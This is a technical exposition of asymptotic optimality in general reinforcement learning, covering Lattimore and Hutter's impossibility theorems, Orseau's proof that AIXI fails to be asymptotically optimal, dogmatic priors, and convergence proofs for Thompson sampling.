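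No deterministic policy is strongly optimal if a program can compute the discount weights. The proof uses two environments with the actions "up" and "down". In $\mu$, "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" always gives 0. A run of "down" counts as long if it holds more than a quarter of the discount weight remaining at its start. For $\gamma = 0.9$, three steps are enough.

1. Suppose a policy $\pi$ is strongly optimal in $\mu$. A long run of "down" forfeits more than a quarter of the attainable value, so at its start the gap is more than 1/8. If $\pi$ made such runs infinitely often, the gap would not go to zero. There is therefore a step $T$ after which $\pi$ never makes one.
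2. Now define $\nu$, which is the same as $\mu$ until step $T$. From then on, "up" still pays 1/2 and "down" still pays 0, but a long run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 for "down" forever.
3. The policy never makes a long run after $T$, so it sees exactly the same rewards in $\nu$ as in $\mu$ and takes the same actions. Its value is at most 1/2.
4. A policy that plays "down" from now on gets 0 for a short while and then 1 forever, which is worth at least 3/4. The gap is therefore at least 1/4 at every step from $T$ on.

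The reward of 1 starts at the third "down" in a row, so with $\gamma = 0.9$, unlocking it is worth $0.9^2 = 0.81$ and the gap is at least 0.31.

The proof doesn't require $\pi$ to be computable, because the environment $\nu$ doesn't simulate the policy. It only contains the number $T$, and a program can contain any fixed number, even one nobody knows how to find. Unlimited computing power would therefore not help a deterministic agent here.

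Kim and Lee read this theorem as ruling out strong $\varepsilon$-optimality for every deterministic policy and every $\varepsilon$ below 1/4. The construction alone gives a smaller bound. It reaches 1/4 by assuming that $\pi$ eventually stops making long runs in $\mu$, but a policy that may fall short by $\varepsilon$ doesn't have to stop. Long runs leave $\pi$ a little over 1/8 below the optimal value in $\mu$, so every deterministic policy has a gap of at least 1/8 infinitely often in one of the two environments. If a run must hold a third of the weight to count as long, the same argument gives 1/6.

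Lattimore and Hutter explain the result by saying that strong optimality essentially forces an agent to stop exploring, after which the environment can change without the agent noticing. That holds for a deterministic agent, but Cohen and colleagues point out that a randomising agent can make exploration less and less likely without ever stopping. For example, with the lock that opens after three "downs" in a row, an agent can play "down" with probability $t^{-1/3}$ at step $t$ until the lock opens. In $\mu$, its gap is at most 0.05 at step 1,000 and 0.005 at step one million. The chance of three "downs" in a row from step $t$ is about $1/t$, and these chances sum to infinity, so if there is a lock, the agent opens it with probability 1. Cohen and colleagues built a randomising agent that is strongly optimal in all computable environments, provided its horizon is bounded.

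### An environment built against the policy

The second result is that no computable deterministic policy is even weakly optimal, whatever the discount function. For any such policy, there is an environment that runs the policy's program on the history so far and gives a reward of 0 if the agent takes the action the program picks and 1 otherwise. The policy always gets 0, while the optimal value is always 1, so the average gap is 1.

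Lattimore and Hutter left open whether a computable policy with access to random numbers could be weakly optimal, though they thought it unlikely. A small change to the environment appears to rule this out for any policy with computable action probabilities. Suppose there are two actions, and at each step the environment estimates the policy's probabilities to within 0.1 and gives a reward of 1 only for the action it estimates to be less likely. The policy takes that action with probability at most 0.6, so its gap is at least 0.4 at every step.

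The hostile environment is about as complex as the policy, and Lattimore and Hutter see little reason to expect the world to be adversarial in this way. They do see a danger when the environment contains another learning agent, because each agent could then gain by becoming more complex than the other. They also note that a program with random numbers can be weakly optimal in a smaller class of environments, provided that all of them are computable and a program can list them. For the full class, Leike later constructed a weakly optimal agent that is limit computable, which AIXI is not.

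### When the horizon grows as fast as the agent's age

The third result also applies to incomputable policies. If the discount weights are $\gamma_k = 1/(k(k+1))$, no deterministic policy is weakly optimal. The weight that remains at step $t$ is $\Gamma_t = 1/t$, and half of it lies in the next $t$ steps. This span grows with the agent's age, from 1,000 steps at age 1,000 to one million steps at age one million.

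The construction again places a reward after a run of "down", but the run now has to last from some step $t$ to step $2t$. In $\mu$, "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 1/4. If a policy plays "down" from $t$ to $2t$, its gap is at least 1/16 during the first half of the run. That half makes up a quarter of the first $2t$ steps, so the average gap over those $2t$ steps is at least 1/64. A policy that makes such runs infinitely often is therefore not weakly optimal in $\mu$, so a weakly optimal policy has to stop making them after some step $T$.

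In $\nu$, such a run after step $T$ unlocks a reward of 1 for "down". From any step after $T$, playing only "down" earns 1/4 over half the remaining weight and 1 over the other half, for a value of 5/8. The policy never unlocks this reward and gets at most 1/2, so its gap is at least 1/8 at every step after $T$, and its long-run average gap is also at least 1/8.

With a fixed horizon, a test of a given length takes up a shrinking share of the agent's life. Here each test takes as long as the agent has already lived, so its share never shrinks. Leike reports a generalisation by Lattimore that no deterministic policy is weakly optimal if the effective horizon for some $\varepsilon$ does not grow more slowly than $t$. This covers the weights $1/t^2$. Those weights made the agent in the safe-arm example patient enough to try the unknown arm, but in the class of all computable environments the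 same patience makes weak optimality impossible for a deterministic policy.

Randomisation also helps here. Leike and colleagues show that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, however fast the horizon grows.

### The burst-exploring agent

Lattimore and Hutter also proved a positive result. For geometric discounting, they constructed an agent that is weakly optimal with probability 1 in the class of all deterministic computable environments. It works as follows:

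- The agent keeps a fixed list of all the environments in the class. Its current model is the first one on the list that is consistent with everything it has seen.
- At each step $t$, it starts a burst of exploration with probability $1/t$. The burst lasts for $\log t$ steps, during which the agent picks its actions by fair coin flips.
- When it is not exploring, it takes the action that would be optimal if its current model were true.

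Outside its bursts, this agent plans by certainty equivalence, which means it treats its current model as true. It explores deliberately only during the bursts, which take up roughly 30 of its first thousand steps and roughly 100 of its first million if the logarithms are natural.

The proof that this is enough exploration first shows that the agent eventually stops changing its model. An environment that contradicts the history once is ruled out permanently, so the agent only moves down the list. It can't move past the true environment $\mu$, which never contradicts the history. If $\mu$ is 40th on the list, the agent changes its model at most 39 times and then keeps one model $\nu$ forever. This model need not be $\mu$, but it fits everything the agent will ever see.

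Suppose that acting on $\nu$ were worse than optimal by an average of $\varepsilon$ in the long run. Then there would be many steps at which following the optimal policy for $\mu$ for $h$ more steps would produce a percept that $\nu$ does not predict. Under geometric discounting, $h$ depends only on $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$, not on the agent's age. These steps are frequent enough that infinitely many bursts start at them. Once bursts are longer than $h$ steps, each of these bursts has a chance of at least $2^{-(h+1)}$ that its coin flips match the optimal policy for $\mu$ for long enough to produce that percept. With infinitely many attempts, one succeeds with probability 1 and refutes $\nu$. But the agent keeps $\nu$ forever, so the supposition was false.

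The guarantee is not useful over any realistic length of time. For $\gamma = 0.9$ and an average shortfall of 0.1, the proof requires $h = 36$. Bursts reach that length only around step $4 \times 10^{15}$, and each then has about a 1 in 137 billion chance of matching the optimal policy throughout.

### Why the bursts must lengthen

The agent explores in bursts because single exploratory steps rarely form a long run. If it explored independently at each step $t$ with probability $1/t$, the probability of exploring at two consecutive steps would be about $1/t^2$. These probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 the agent would explore twice in a row only finitely many times.

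Bursts of a fixed length have the same weakness when a reward takes more steps to reach than one burst lasts. Suppose every burst lasts ten steps. Let "up" give a reward of 0.1 and "down" give 0, and let 11 "downs" in a row unlock a reward of 1 for "down" forever. With $\gamma = 0.9$, opening the lock is worth $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35, so the optimal policy opens it. The agent can do so only if two bursts run together, which again happens only finitely often. If the lock appears late enough, the agent will almost certainly never open it and will get 0.1 forever.

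Longer bursts would solve this case, but for any fixed length $L$ there is another environment in which "up" gives a reward of less than $\gamma^L$ and the lock needs $L + 1$ "downs". A fixed length can therefore keep the average gap below a chosen $\varepsilon$, but to bring the gap to zero, the burst length has to grow without bound. According to Leike, the general requirement is to explore for an entire effective horizon, infinitely often. The exploration has to last that long because rewards within the horizon can change the agent's value by more than $\varepsilon$. It has to recur because the environment may unlock a new path after any number of failed tests.

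Bursts must also be short enough that the fraction of time the agent spends exploring goes to zero. With a constant horizon, bursts of length $\log t$ meet both requirements, and Lattimore and Hutter expect a version of the agent to work for horizons that grow no faster than $\log t$. Their agent is incomputable because no program can list all and only the computable environments, which the agent would need to find the first consistent one. They suggest that if the list runs from simple environments to complex ones, the agent will probably behave much like AIXI, except that it never stops exploring. They believe AIXI would become weakly optimal if it explored in similar bursts, but leave the proof as an open problem.

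## Why AIXI is not asymptotically optimal

Hutter conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments, but Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that it is not. People often confuse his theorem with two other negative results, one about deterministic policies and one about badly chosen priors. The three results have different assumptions and conclusions.

| Result | Agents and priors | Discounting | What it rules out |
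|---|---|---|---|
| Orseau's theorem | Bayes-optimal agents with any fixed prior that gives every computable environment positive weight | Any computable discount function that never reaches zero weight | All four kinds of asymptotic optimality |
| Impossibility theorem | All deterministic policies, whatever their prior | Any computable discount function | Strong optimality |
| Impossibility theorem, long horizons | All deterministic policies, whatever their prior | Horizons that grow as fast as the agent's age | Weak optimality |
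| Dogmatic prior | AIXI with a specially built universal prior | Any, though the damage depends on the horizon | Good performance even in simple settings such as bandits |
| Indifference prior | AIXI with a specially built universal prior | Finite lifetime only | Any reason to prefer one policy to another |

### Orseau's theorem

The safe-arm agent stopped exploring because its prior gave the unknown arm too little weight. Orseau's theorem shows more generally that, for any choice of weights, there is an environment in which the agent stops exploring too early. Leike's proof needs only two actions, here called "stay" and "go".

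1. In the environment $\mu$, "stay" pays 1/2. "Go" sends the agent down a corridor that pays 0 at every step and then leads back to the start. An agent that sets off at step $t$ finds a corridor so long that at most $1/t$ of the remaining discount weight is left when it gets back. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the corridor takes 44 steps at step 100 and 132 steps at step one million.
2. Suppose AIXI sets off down the corridor infinitely often. Its true value each time is at most $1/(2t)$, which goes to zero.
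3. AIXI learns to predict the results of its own policy, so the value it expects must approach its true value. The value it expects when it sets off must therefore go to zero too.
4. However, $\mu$ is deterministic and never makes a wrong prediction, so its weight never falls below the prior weight $w(\mu)$. Always staying would earn 1/2 in $\mu$. AIXI chooses the policy with the highest expected value, so it always expects at least $w(\mu)/2$. This contradicts step 3, so AIXI sets off only finitely often. Let $T$ be a step after its last return.
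5. Now let $\nu$ be the same as $\mu$ until step $T$, after which "go" pays 1 every time. AIXI receives the same percepts in $\nu$ as in $\mu$, so it keeps staying. Its value is 1/2 and the optimal value is 1.

For example, suppose $\mu$ has a prior weight of 1/1,000. AIXI then always expects a value of at least 0.0005. If it sets off at step 10,000, its true value is at most 0.00005, so its forecast is too high by at least 0.00045. AIXI can make errors of that size only finitely many times, but the proof gives no bound on the number, so AIXI may explore for a very long time before it stops.

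This argument works only if the corridor lengthens. If crossing it always took ten steps, an agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ could set off and still have a value of about 0.17, far above 0.0005, so there would be no contradiction.

AIXI makes no mistake in $\mu$, where staying is the best policy, but it fails in $\nu$, where an action that was useless for a long time becomes valuable without any visible sign. According to Leike, Orseau calls this the "good enough effect", because the agent settles on a strategy that seems good enough and stops checking the alternatives.

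The gap in $\nu$ is 1/2 at every step from $T$ on, so AIXI fails all four kinds of asymptotic optimality there. A different prior may change $T$ but can't eliminate it. Giving more weight to environments where "go" eventually yields reward might keep AIXI exploring longer, but the class would still contain an environment that changes after AIXI stops exploring. The argument requires a large class, with a version of $\nu$ for every possible $T$.

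Lattimore and Hutter call the result somewhat surprising, because people normally assume that Bayesian agents handle exploration in a principled way. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau took the result as a sign of how hard reinforcement learning is and proposed an agent that pursues knowledge instead of reward.

### What follows from determinism alone

The proof of Lattimore and Hutter's impossibility theorem also uses a reward that becomes available after the agent has stopped looking for it, but the theorem does not involve Bayesian reasoning. It applies to AIXI only because AIXI can be written as a deterministic policy.

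The two proofs also give different reasons why the agent stops exploring. The impossibility proof assumes that the policy is optimal in one environment, whereas Orseau's proof derives the end of exploration from AIXI's own forecasts, without assuming that AIXI does well in any environment.

Under geometric discounting, the impossibility theorem allows an incomputable deterministic policy to be weakly optimal, so Orseau's theorem is needed to show that AIXI is not. With the discount weights $1/(k(k+1))$, the impossibility theorem alone rules out weak optimality for AIXI. It also rules out weak optimality for AIXI*tl*, the restricted version that a computer could run in principle, because no computable deterministic policy is weakly optimal under any discounting.

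Breaking ties at random would not make AIXI asymptotically optimal. The impossibility theorem would no longer formally apply, but Orseau's theorem, as Leike states it, covers every Bayes-optimal policy, however it breaks ties. For randomness to help, AIXI would have to randomise at times when it calculates that one action is better, and then it would no longer be Bayes-optimal.

### Why the self-optimising theorem does not help

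AIXI does not become optimal in every class of environments where some agent can. Under geometric discounting, the burst-exploring agent is weakly optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments, but AIXI is not. Hutter's 2002 theorem seems to contradict Orseau's because it is easy to misread as saying that AIXI becomes optimal wherever any agent can.

The proof shows where the reading goes wrong. Take any history $h$, and let $\pi_t$ be some policy that takes over at step $t$. Leaving $h$ out of the value terms,

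$$w(\mu \mid h)\big(V^*_\mu - V^{\pi^*_\xi}_\mu\big) \;\leq\; \sum_\nu w(\nu \mid h)\big(V^*_\nu - V^{\pi^*_\xi}_\nu\big) \;\leq\; \sum_\nu w(\nu \mid h)\big(V^*_\nu - V^{\pi_t}_\nu\big).$$

The left-hand inequality holds because the sum includes the term for $\mu$ and no term is negative. The right-hand inequality holds because AIXI has the highest average value under the current weights, and so the smallest average shortfall. The weight of the true environment stays above zero with probability 1. So if there are policies $\pi_t$ whose average shortfall vanishes along this history, AIXI's gap in $\mu$ vanishes too.

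A proof that AIXI is strongly optimal would need such policies along AIXI's own history. The environments from Orseau's proof show that none exist in the class of all computable environments. Once AIXI has stopped exploring, $\mu$ and $\nu$ both fit everything it will ever see. Let $D$ be the expected share of the remaining discount weight that comes after a policy's first "go". The policy loses about $D/2$ in $\mu$, where "go" wastes nearly all of that weight, and at least $(1-D)/2$ in $\nu$, where "stay" earns half of what it could. These losses add up to about 1/2, so at every step the policy is about 1/4 or more below the optimum in at least one of the two environments. Since both environments keep positive weight, the average shortfall on the right of the inequality can't go to zero.

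The theorem does help if another policy has done the exploring. Leike considers a policy that acts only to gain information, and finds that AIXI would do nearly as well as possible if it took over from that policy late enough. Leike rejects this switch as a way to build a strongly optimal agent, because the agent would need to know the true environment to tell when AIXI's gap is small enough.

### The dogmatic prior

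Orseau's theorem allows AIXI to behave sensibly for millions of steps before it fails. Leike and Hutter proved that under some universal priors, AIXI can behave badly from the first step. For any computable policy $\pi$, however foolish, and any small $\varepsilon > 0$, they construct such a prior under which AIXI follows $\pi$ as long as $\pi$'s expected value stays above $\varepsilon$.

Start from an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$ and define an environment $\nu$. While the agent obeys $\pi$, the percepts in $\nu$ have exactly the probabilities that $\xi$ gives them. After any deviation, $\nu$ pays 0 forever. A program can approximate $\nu$ from below, because it can do so for $\xi$ and can compute $\pi$, so $\nu$ belongs to AIXI's class. The new mixture is

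$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi.$$

This is a universal mixture because every environment in the class keeps at least $\varepsilon/2$ times its old weight, and the definition allows the weights to sum to less than 1.

Suppose the agent has obeyed $\pi$ so far. Then $\nu$ and $\xi$ give the history $h$ the same probability, and the posterior weight of $\nu$ is

$$\frac{\frac{1}{2}\nu(h)}{\frac{1}{2}\nu(h) + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi(h)} = \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

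The formula does not depend on the history, so AIXI learns nothing about $\nu$ by obeying, however long it does so. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it gives $\nu$ a probability of 10/11 at every step.

Now compare the two choices. If AIXI goes on obeying, $\nu$ and $\xi$ predict the same rewards, and the expected value is $V^\pi_\xi(h)$. If it deviates, it gets nothing in $\nu$ and at most 1 otherwise, so the expected value is at most

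$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon} \times 0 + \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} \times 1 = \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, deviating is worth at most 0.091, so AIXI keeps any policy that it expects to earn more than 0.1.

AIXI may deviate from $\pi$ once its expected value of following $\pi$ has fallen far enough below $\varepsilon$, since it then has little to lose. A single positive reward after deviating permanently rules out $\nu$, which gives such a reward probability zero. But if $\pi$ earns a modest steady reward in a deterministic environment, one can choose $\varepsilon$ small enough that AIXI never deviates. AIXI's expected value of following $\pi$ is positive at every step and approaches the steady reward, so it has a positive lower bound, and any $\varepsilon$ below that bound is small enough.

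The environment doesn't have to be complicated. Leike and Hutter describe several cases:

- In a bandit, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on any arm with a positive expected reward.
- In a Markov decision process, it can keep AIXI in any loop with positive expected rewards.
- In a prediction task that pays 1 for each correctly predicted bit, it can make AIXI follow a policy that gets only every third bit right. Guessing at random would get half of them right.

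AIXI's failure at prediction depends on it looking ahead. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a policy that is right every third time has a value of at least 0.29 at every step, because a correct guess is never more than three steps away. If only the next reward counts and AIXI has learned the sequence, the policy's expected value falls close to zero before each wrong guess. AIXI then deviates from the policy, and Leike and Hutter note that it succeeds at prediction with a horizon of one step.

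The punishment doesn't have to be permanent either. Leike points out that a similar prior traps Bayes-optimal agents even if they can always return to any state, as long as their horizon is bounded. For $\gamma = 0.9$, an environment that gives zero reward for 44 steps after a deviation and then lets the agent recover fully leaves at most 1% of the value. This deters the agent almost as much as a permanent loss of reward. If the horizon grew without limit, a punishment of fixed length would eventually become negligible.

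### Why the universal machine matters for action

A universal prior depends on the universal machine that runs the programs, but the choice of machine matters little for prediction. A compiler lets one machine run programs written for another. If the compiler is 100 bits long, switching machines makes every program at most 100 bits longer, and the bound on the number of mistakes made by Solomonoff's predictor rises by about 140. Results of this kind are called invariance theorems.

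The dogmatic prior shows that no such theorem can hold for AIXI. According to Leike and Hutter, a compiler of only $\lceil \log_2(1/\varepsilon) \rceil$ bits is needed to run the original machine on the machine behind the dogmatic prior. That is 4 bits for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 10 bits for $\varepsilon = 0.001$. A predictor with a poor prior sees its errors, and four extra bits raise the bound on its mistakes by about six. The same four bits can make AIXI follow a bad policy forever, because it may never take the action that would reveal its errors.

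Requiring short compilers in both directions does not rule out every dogmatic machine. The compiler that runs the dogmatic machine on the original one has to describe the original machine, the policy and $\varepsilon$, and this description can be short if the policy is as simple as "always pull left". Leike and Hutter also observe that the problem of choosing a reference machine remains, because compilers have to be measured against one.

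In 2010, Markus Müller tried to find natural machines without a reference point. He used the length of a compiler to set the probability that one universal machine simulates another, then looked for a distribution over machines that this process would leave unchanged, but no such distribution exists.

### A prior that makes every policy optimal

Leike and Hutter also constructed an indifference prior, for an AIXI that counts only the rewards from a fixed number of steps $m$. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. The prior uses a new universal machine, which reads the first $m$ bits of its program as instructions. If bit $t$ is 1, the machine swaps the agent's action at step $t$ for the other action before passing it on, and if bit $t$ is 0, it leaves the action alone. The rest of the program then runs on the original machine.

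The prior treats program bits as fair coin flips, so at each step the action has an even chance of being swapped. Whatever the agent does, the program after the list receives 0 or 1 with equal probability. Earlier percepts carry no information about the later bits of the list. The agent's actions therefore do not affect the percepts it expects during its lifetime, so every policy is Bayes-optimal and AIXI's behavior depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

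This result does not bear on asymptotic optimality, since the agent has a finite lifetime. It is also easier to dismiss than the dogmatic prior, because it requires a machine with no programs shorter than $m$ bits and no longer holds if AIXI's lifetime grows while the machine stays the same. A Solomonoff predictor with such a machine would have a similar problem, because a bound on its mistakes guarantees nothing if it is larger than the number of predictions the predictor makes.

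Leike also constructs a prior that makes AIXI*tl* fail. This agent only uses programs that it can prove never overstate their own value. Leike's universal machine searches for a contradiction in ordinary arithmetic while it runs other programs, and outputs an impossibly high value if it finds one. Assuming that arithmetic is consistent, the machine never finds one, so it behaves like a normal machine. But Gödel showed that arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so there is no proof in arithmetic that any program meets the agent's requirement. AIXI*tl* therefore has no programs to choose from and takes no action.

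### Intelligence and Pareto optimality

These priors also undermine other claims that AIXI is optimal. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007 to measure an agent's intelligence by its average value over all environments, weighted by a universal prior:

$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi) = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\, V^\pi_\nu.$$

This is the value of $\pi$ in the mixture at the first step, which AIXI maximises, so AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure uses AIXI's own prior. Leike and Hutter show what happens if the measure uses a different prior.

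A computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the minimum intelligence by copying the worst possible behaviour for enough steps to cover nearly all the discount weight. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow this policy for those steps. AIXI with this prior is maximally intelligent when measured by its own prior, but almost minimally intelligent when measured by the original one.

We can also keep AIXI fixed and change how the measure weights environments. If AIXI's first action is $a$, we can put 99% of the weight on an environment that gives reward 0 forever after $a$ and reward 1 forever after any other first action. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while the best policy scores at least 0.99. Conversely, for any computable policy, there is a prior under which it scores almost as high as possible. Leike and Hutter give the example of a policy that does nothing.

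A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This criterion doesn't depend on the prior, and Hutter proved that AIXI meets it. But Leike and Hutter proved that every policy meets it in the class of all computable environments, so it doesn't distinguish AIXI from other policies. For policy B to dominate policy A, the two must act differently after some history that both could produce. One can then build an environment that produces that history and afterwards gives a reward of 1 forever for A's action and 0 forever for any other. A does better than B there, so B doesn't dominate A. The environment is computable even if A is not, because it only has to store one finite history and one action.

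Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence, dependent on the choice of universal machine.

### Whether a prior can be bad

Some people object that the dogmatic prior is contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that its universal machine should be considered unnatural. Several commenters on *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid*, a blog post about their result, suspect that an ordinary, unmodified programming language would avoid the problem, but no one in the discussion proves it.

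This objection does limit what the dogmatic prior shows, because Leike and Hutter prove only that some universal priors are terrible, not that a typical one is. But the objection needs an account of which machines are natural, and attempts to give one have so far failed. It also doesn't apply to Orseau's theorem, which holds for every fixed prior. A natural machine might delay AIXI's failure or confine it to stranger environments, but it would not make AIXI asymptotically optimal.

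Under the dogmatic prior, the environment that deters AIXI from exploring has a probability of 10/11, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Some commenters compare this to Pascal's mugging, but there a tiny probability of an enormous payoff dominates the decision, so an agent could avoid the problem by ignoring very small probabilities. Doing that here would make things worse, because the ordinary environments are the unlikely ones.

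A different objection is that a prior can't be bad if the agent really holds it. Anyone who was 10/11 sure that disobedience leads to an eternity without reward would be right to obey. Orseau seems somewhat sympathetic to this view. In the abstract of *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013), which extends the 2010 result, he grants that AIXI can be suboptimal but adds that its behaviour "is still the most rational one".

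This defence works for a person with good grounds for the belief, but it is much weaker for AIXI, whose prior comes from an arbitrary choice of universal machine. Universal priors were originally appealing because they seemed to make this choice unimportant. If the defence requires a prior that somebody has reason to hold, universality is not enough, and one still has to say where the right prior comes from.

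In the discussion of *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid*, one commenter doubts that a uniquely correct prior exists and suggests a training phase instead. A human operator would force the agent to try actions it would not choose, so that it could learn that they don't have the bad consequences it expects. This would correct the dogmatic prior as Leike and Hutter define it, because a positive reward after one forced deviation would reduce the weight of $\nu$ to zero.

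But a small change to the prior makes this training ineffective. Suppose training ends at step $T$. Let $\nu$ behave exactly like $\xi$ up to step $T$, whatever the agent does, and give reward 0 forever only after the agent deviates from $\pi$ at a later step. During training, $\nu$ and $\xi$ assign every history the same probability, so the posterior weight of $\nu$ is still $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ when training ends. AIXI then follows $\pi$ just as before. Longer training doesn't help, because such a prior exists for every $T$.

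In another commenter's example, the agent's prior gives a large weight to a world exactly like ours, except that wonderful things happen if someone blows up the sun. Ordinary training would not change this belief, and no responsible operator could test it. Unlike the dogmatic prior, which makes the agent too timid, this prior makes it too eager to explore.

An agent that never stops exploring can eventually overcome any of these priors, which is how the asymptotically optimal agents get their guarantees. Leike and Hutter warn that such an agent has to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The commenter who raised the exploding sun makes a similar point with two theories of physics that fit all the data so far. One experiment would tell them apart, but it would destroy the universe if the first theory is true. Whether to run it depends on how probable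 that theory is, so a rule that fixes a minimum amount of exploration regardless of the prior could require the experiment even when that theory is too probable to justify the risk.

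## Thompson sampling in general environments

Leike and colleagues showed that an agent can avoid AIXI's failure and still learn by Bayes' rule. They used Thompson sampling, which keeps the prior and the posterior and changes only how the agent chooses its actions.

William Thompson proposed this method for bandits in 1933, and Malcolm Strens adapted it to Markov decision processes in 2000. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun suggested it for general environments in 2010, but their convergence proof covers only finite classes of environments and requires strong technical assumptions. The proof by Leike and colleagues works for any countable class that contains the true environment.

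### The algorithm

The agent has a sequence of small numbers $\varepsilon_t$ that decreases to zero. It repeats two steps forever:

1. Draw an environment $\rho$ from the posterior $w(\cdot \mid h_{<t})$.
2. Follow $\pi^*_\rho$, the optimal policy for $\rho$, for one effective horizon, which is $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps.

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent follows each draw for 44 steps when $\varepsilon_t = 0.01$ and 66 steps when $\varepsilon_t = 0.001$. It updates its posterior after every percept, but the new weights affect its actions only at the next draw.

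*On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality*, a shorter account by Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, compares Thompson sampling with Bayes-optimal planning. A Bayes-optimal agent finds the best policy for the average of the environments, whereas Thompson sampling averages the environments' individual best policies by following each one with a probability equal to its environment's weight.

A Thompson sampling agent plans as if the environment it sampled were the true one, so it places no value on learning more about the environment. In effect, it plans by certainty equivalence, using a random draw from its posterior instead of a best estimate. All of its exploration comes from the randomness of the draw.

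### Why sampling does not freeze

In the safe-arm example, the Bayes-optimal agent with $p = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.9$ never tries the unknown arm. A sampling agent with the same beliefs draws the environment in which the unknown arm is good one time in 20, and then pulls that arm. Otherwise it pulls the safe arm, which leaves $p$ at 0.05 for the next draw. The probability that it never draws the good-arm environment in 100 tries is about 0.6%.

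If the arm is good, the first pull raises $p$ to 1 and the agent keeps pulling it from then on. If the arm is bad, the first pull lowers $p$ to 0, but the agent is committed to its draw and keeps pulling until the draw ends. With 44 steps to a draw, it loses 22 units of reward, although the first pull had already shown that the arm was bad and lost only 0.5.

Thompson sampling also overcomes the dogmatic prior. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the environment that punishes departures from the prescribed policy has 10/11 of the weight, so about one draw in eleven picks a different environment. If that environment's optimal policy departs from the prescribed policy, a single positive reward after the departure rules out the punishing environment.

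Leike explains the general case by sorting the environments into three groups:

- In some environments, the optimal policy is also nearly optimal in the true environment $\mu$. Drawing one of these does no harm.
- Some environments have a higher optimal value than $\mu$. If the agent draws one, its rewards fall short of the prediction, and the environment loses weight.
- Some environments have a lower optimal value than $\mu$. Drawing one may teach the agent nothing, because $\mu$ may behave exactly as predicted under that policy. These environments lose weight when the agent draws from the first group and gets more reward than they predicted.

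The first group always contains $\mu$ itself, and the weight of $\mu$ doesn't go to zero, so the agent keeps drawing from this group.

This argument is easy to make exact when the environments are deterministic. In a stochastic class, disappointing rewards may be bad luck, so Leike and colleagues prove the theorem differently.

### Why each draw lasts a full horizon

Some rewards appear only after a long run of unrewarded actions, as we saw with the burst-exploring agent. The lock in that example opens after 11 "downs" in a row. An agent that holds each draw for a full horizon completes the run whenever it draws the environment with the lock, but an agent that draws afresh at every step has to draw that environment 11 times in a row. If the environment has a weight of 0.05, the probability of this is about $5 \times 10^{-15}$.

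That probability is tiny but constant, so the second agent would still open the lock eventually. If the horizon grows, it may never do so. Under the discount weights $1/(k(k+1))$, the runs that matter last from step $t$ to step $2t$. Even if the environment with the lock has weight 1/2, the chance of drawing it $t$ times in a row is $2^{-t}$. These chances have a finite sum over $t$, so with probability 1 the agent completes only finitely many such runs. An agent that holds its draws completes the run with probability 1/2 at each draw, however long the run is, so the theorem needs no condition on the horizon.

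### The proof of optimality in mean

Let the true environment $\mu$ be any member of the class. The proof that the sampling policy $\pi_T$ is optimal in mean has five steps.

**The true environment's weight doesn't go to zero.** When $\mu$ generates the percepts, the reciprocal $1/w(\mu \mid h_{<t})$ is a martingale, meaning its expected next value equals its current one. A non-negative martingale converges to a finite limit with probability 1, so the weight of $\mu$ can't go to zero. By a standard martingale inequality, the weight also has at most a 1% chance of ever falling below a hundredth of its prior value.

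The posterior weight of each environment is a martingale under the mixture, so every weight converges. After some step, a finite set of environments holds all but a fraction $\delta$ of the total weight, and the weights in this set barely change. Let $w_{\min}$ be the lowest weight that any environment in this set ever has. It is positive because none of these weights goes to zero.

The distance $D(\mu^\pi, \rho^\pi)$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that $\mu$ and $\rho$ assign to any event within the horizon when $\pi$ chooses the actions. By the Blackwell–Dubins merging theorem, the posterior-weighted average distance between the environments and the mixture under $\pi_T$ goes to zero in expectation. So nearly all the posterior weight is eventually on environments whose predictions under $\pi_T$ are close to those of $\mu$.

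**They also agree about each other's optimal policies.** This is where the random draws matter. Take any environment $\nu$ in the finite set. The agent follows $\pi^*_\nu$ over the whole horizon ahead with probability at least $w_{\min}^2$. The weight is squared because the horizon may extend past the next draw, in which case the agent has to draw $\nu$ twice. Every history that $\pi^*_\nu$ could produce is therefore at least $w_{\min}^2$ times as likely under $\pi_T$, and so

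$$D(\mu^{\pi^*_\nu}, \rho^{\pi^*_\nu}) \;\leq\; \frac{1}{w_{\min}^2}\, D(\mu^{\pi_T}, \rho^{\pi_T}).$$

If the lowest weight is 0.1 and the disagreement about the sampling policy is 0.0001, the disagreement about $\pi^*_\nu$ is at most 0.01. For any small $\beta$, the agent can wait until the right-hand side is below $2\beta$. Rewards beyond the horizon add at most another $\beta$, so the values of $\pi^*_\nu$ under $\mu$ and $\rho$ differ by less than $3\beta$.

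**A policy that is optimal in the draw is nearly optimal in $\mu$.** Suppose that the agent has drawn $\rho$. Then

$$V^*_\mu = V^{\pi^*_\mu}_\mu < V^{\pi^*_\mu}_\rho + 3\beta \leq V^{\pi^*_\rho}_\rho + 3\beta < V^{\pi^*_\rho}_\mu + 6\beta.$$

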